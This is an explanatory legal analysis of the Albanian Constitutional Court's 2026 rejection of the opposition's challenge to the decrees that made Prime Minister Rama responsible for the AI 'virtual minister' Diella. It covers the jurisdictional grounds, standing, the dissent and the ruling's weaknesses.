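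## How the Constitutional Court decided the challenge

Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenge to the two decrees on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that it had no power to review the sentences about Diella, so the decrees stay in force without a formal finding that they are constitutional. To explain why it lacked this power, the Court had to decide what Diella is, and it concluded that Diella is a computer program and holds no office.

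### From the announcement to the ruling

Sali Berisha announced the challenge at a meeting of the Democratic Party's deputies. According to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*, he accused President Begaj of a serious violation of the constitution and wanted the party to take the decree to the Court urgently. The party also planned to challenge a change to the Assembly's rules that the Socialists had passed the same day. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Decision no. 18* (2026) dates the Assembly's decision to 16 September 2025, so Berisha probably spoke the day after Begaj signed the second decree.

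The party won the case about the Assembly's rules. The Socialists had increased the number of parliamentary committees. On 23 February 2026, the Court annulled the change because of the rushed procedure and the way the Assembly had called its meetings (Alfa Press, *The Constitutional Court annuls the Assembly's decision*, 2026). The Court was therefore willing to rule against Rama's majority in the same year it rejected the Diella case.

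Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies brought the Diella application. Article 134 of the constitution lets one-fifth of the Assembly, or 28 deputies, start a case. The applicants asked the Court to annul only Article 2 of decree no. 331 and the second sentence of Article 1, point 1, of decree no. 333. If they had won, Rama and his ministers would have stayed in office, and AKSHI could probably have kept running the software.

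The judges examined the case on 26 May 2026 on the documents alone, although they had held a public session on the committees. Startmag expected a ruling on 2 June, but the Court took until October. It then issued a statement, which Epoka e Re printed in full, calling the matter new and saying it had not previously taken a position on such a question in the context of AI. The statement mentions objections from the other parties but does not set them out.

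### What the deputies argued

The deputies claimed that Begaj had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. They also alleged breaches of the separation of powers and of the rules on appointing ministers, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026).

These claims conflict. If the decrees created a ministerial post, Begaj should have followed the procedure for filling one, but if they only added to Rama's duties, there was no new post to fill. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and it was reasonable here because either claim, if correct, would have been a reason to annul the sentences. The claim about Rama's duties was much stronger, because it relied on the rule that a president has only the powers that the constitution and the laws expressly give him, and the court could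 apply that rule without deciding what Diella is.

The opposition's political case was broader. Startmag describes it as an objection to giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices. Gazment Bardhi, the leader of the party's deputies, dismissed Diella as propaganda meant to cover up the administration's failings. He may well be right, but this did not help the application, because if Diella is only propaganda, the decrees gave it no public tasks.

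### Why the Court could not review the decrees

Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case that the Court can hear. The judges considered letters (c), (ç) and (e) of its first point. (In the Albanian alphabet, ç comes after c.)

Letter (c) covers normative acts, which lay down general rules. It allows abstract review, in which the Court checks a rule against the constitution even if it has not yet harmed anyone. This suited the opposition, because one-fifth of the deputies can request this review without showing that the rule affects them.

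The Court found that the sentences about Diella address one person, Prime Minister Rama, whom Begaj was appointing, and concern an individual legal relationship, so they are not general rules. The judges accepted that the wording could affect Rama legally, but not that it created new powers or structures by itself. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) describes this in its headline as a finding that no new ministry was created.

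Begaj's sentences are part of the appointment of one prime minister, Rama, and his cabinet. On the Court's reading, Rama's successor would not inherit the responsibility unless a president decreed it again. A decree requiring every Albanian prime minister to maintain a virtual minister would look much more like a general rule. Unlike Begaj's decree, the Assembly's rules on committees apply to all deputies and remain in force until the Assembly changes them.

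Letter (ç) covers disputes over powers between state bodies. The deputies had complained that the president interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly, and the Court accepted that this could amount to such a dispute. It also held that whether a dispute exists depends on the nature of the powers and the effect of one body's act on another's, not on whether the bodies involved think they are in conflict. This helped the opposition, because none of the three bodies had complained about Begaj.

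But the deputies lacked standing, the right to bring this kind of case. An applicant under letter (ç) must be one of the bodies in conflict or have suffered directly from the conflict. The 39 deputies had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed.

Deputies have used letter (ç) when they had such a power to defend. The Court's website (Gjykata Kushtetuese, 2025) records two examples. In 2023, the Court decided an application by one-tenth of the deputies, who claimed that the Assembly had infringed their right to seek the end of another deputy's mandate because of a conflict with the office. In the other case, 38 deputies took the Assembly to court in a dispute about investigating the use of state resources in the 2025 election. Article 77 of the constitution obliges the Assembly to set up an investigative committee if a quarter of its members request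 one, so the 38 deputies had a right of their own at stake.

A group of 39 deputies has no comparable right over the cabinet. The deputies could argue that Begaj and Rama had deprived the Assembly of a proper vote on Diella, but that vote belongs to the Assembly as a whole, which the Socialists control.

Letter (e) comes closest to most people's objection to Diella. It lets the Court check whether constitutional office-holders, including ministers, are eligible, whether they hold a conflicting post, and whether their election was valid. Gjykata Kushtetuese (2025) records an ordinary case, which concerned a named person's election to a specific office. Naureda Llagami, relying partly on letter (e), asked the Court to annul the High Court judges' election of Asim Vokshi as a constitutional judge and to send the matter back so that they could declare her elected instead.

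The Court found no equivalent in the Diella case. It held that the decrees, whatever terms they used, did not concern a specific constitutional office-holder whose eligibility or appointment it could check.

### What the Court said about Diella

In its published reasons, which Zëri quotes, the Court describes the virtual minister as an inanimate AI program that is not a natural person with legal capacity and cannot act independently. The Court says it has no rights of its own that would make it an independent subject in civil or administrative dealings. It concluded that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to the program.

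The judges also found that Diella is not a ministry, because it lacks an organisational structure, financial independence and legal responsibility for its own acts.

Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, a report for the public broadcaster RTSH, similarly writes that the Court found that Diella has no legal personality and exercises no public functions. Aleksi also reports a finding that creating the platform is within the prime minister's powers. This finding comes close to answering the deputies' claim about Rama's responsibility, even though the Court had decided that it could not hear that claim.

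The October statement's most far-reaching finding is that a technological tool cannot create, transfer, expand or replace public powers. The Court added that AI does not change who is accountable for the use of those powers. It based this on the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do.

The Court could have rejected the application without that passage, since none of the three grounds depends on it, but it may be the most useful part of the ruling. The government can cite it to show that Diella has not taken over anyone's job. If a ministry ever let Diella choose the winner of a tender, a company could cite the passage against the government, because the ministry would have treated a tool as if it held a public power.

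The Court described Diella as a platform used to process data in public procurement, but that use was still mostly planned.

### The dissent

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. Zëri, citing the state news agency ATSH, reports that they would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional. Eight judges sat in the committees case in February, so if the same eight decided this one, the vote was six to two.

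Zëri reports the dissenters' conclusion but not their reasoning. They must have disagreed with the majority about jurisdiction as well as the constitution, because the Court cannot annul an act that Article 131 does not let it review. Letter (c) seems the most likely basis for jurisdiction. To use it, they would have had to treat the sentences as more than a personal instruction to Rama, perhaps because a "virtual minister" affects how the whole government is organised. Letter (e) would have been harder to use because it requires an office-holder, and the only candidate was Diella.

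### Is the ruling circular?

The majority's reasoning on letter (e) has an obvious weakness. The majority found that Diella is a program without legal capacity and concluded that the eligibility rules do not apply, so Diella's failure to qualify as a minister protects the decrees from review. If Begaj had appointed a seventeen-year-old, the Court could have checked the appointee's age and annulled the appointment. On the majority's reasoning, it could do nothing about a decree appointing a horse, because a horse has no legal capacity either.

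The Court's own ruling in the Gent Cakaj case makes the problem worse, because it requires that an appointment "should guarantee the fulfillment of constitutional qualities for this function", as quoted in Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President’s Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister*. That guarantee would mean little if it did not apply to candidates who had none of those qualities.

This objection would succeed if the majority had relied only on Diella's lack of legal capacity. But the October statement also gives a reason that does not depend on what Diella is. The sentences create no powers or structures, and they assign a task to Rama. Begaj made the prime minister responsible for Diella and called it a virtual minister, but he did not appoint it.

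The difference would matter if a president wrote "Diella is appointed minister". That decree would be an attempt to fill a constitutional office, and the Court ought to be able to annul it because the appointee is not a person. The majority should have made this clear. Read on its own, the passage on legal capacity suggests that the Court could not review even an outright appointment of a machine, which the judges can hardly have intended.

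The Court has a good answer to the claim that the decrees created a minister, but its answer to the claim about Rama's extra responsibility is weaker. The Court accepted that these provisions can have a legal effect on the prime minister, and a court could annul that effect even though the provisions create no power.

The majority apparently thought that Rama could set up the platform anyway. If so, annulling the sentences would have changed very little in practice. But the deputies' complaint was about the president. Although a prime minister can commission software without a decree, that does not mean a president may add running it to the prime minister's official responsibilities. The Court left that question open.

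The same gap would have appeared if Begaj had made Rama responsible for a fleet of buses instead of an AI system. Suppose, by contrast, that a president decreed that the prime minister was also responsible for governing Tirana. Letter (c) might not cover the decree, because it would address one person, but the municipality could bring a dispute under letter (ç), because the decree would take away its powers. With Diella, the bodies whose powers were arguably at stake were the prime minister, the cabinet and the Assembly. Rama's party controls all three, and none had any reason to sue.

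The majority was therefore right that there was no minister to remove. Its choice not to examine the president's power to add to Rama's duties is harder to defend, although the rules on standing gave it a respectable reason.

### What could still reach a court

The deputies cannot appeal, because Article 132 makes the Constitutional Court's decisions final. The European Court of Human Rights is not a promising alternative, since it hears applicants who claim to be victims of a rights violation, and this complaint was about how state bodies divide their powers. A future Assembly with a different majority would have standing in a dispute with the president, but by then the sentences would probably have lapsed along with Rama's government.

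The ruling left the decrees in force, but the Court did not endorse Diella as a minister or find that Diella had been appointed. Some coverage could suggest that it did. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) correctly reports that the decrees stand, but its headline refers to an appointment.

A stronger case would probably have to come from someone harmed by Diella's work. A company that lost a tender because of the system could go to the administrative courts and, after exhausting its other remedies, to the Constitutional Court under letter (f) of Article 131, which covers complaints about violations of constitutional rights. The Court has now ruled that officials may not let a program exercise their power, so the company could argue that the officials had done this and would not have to prove anything about ministers.
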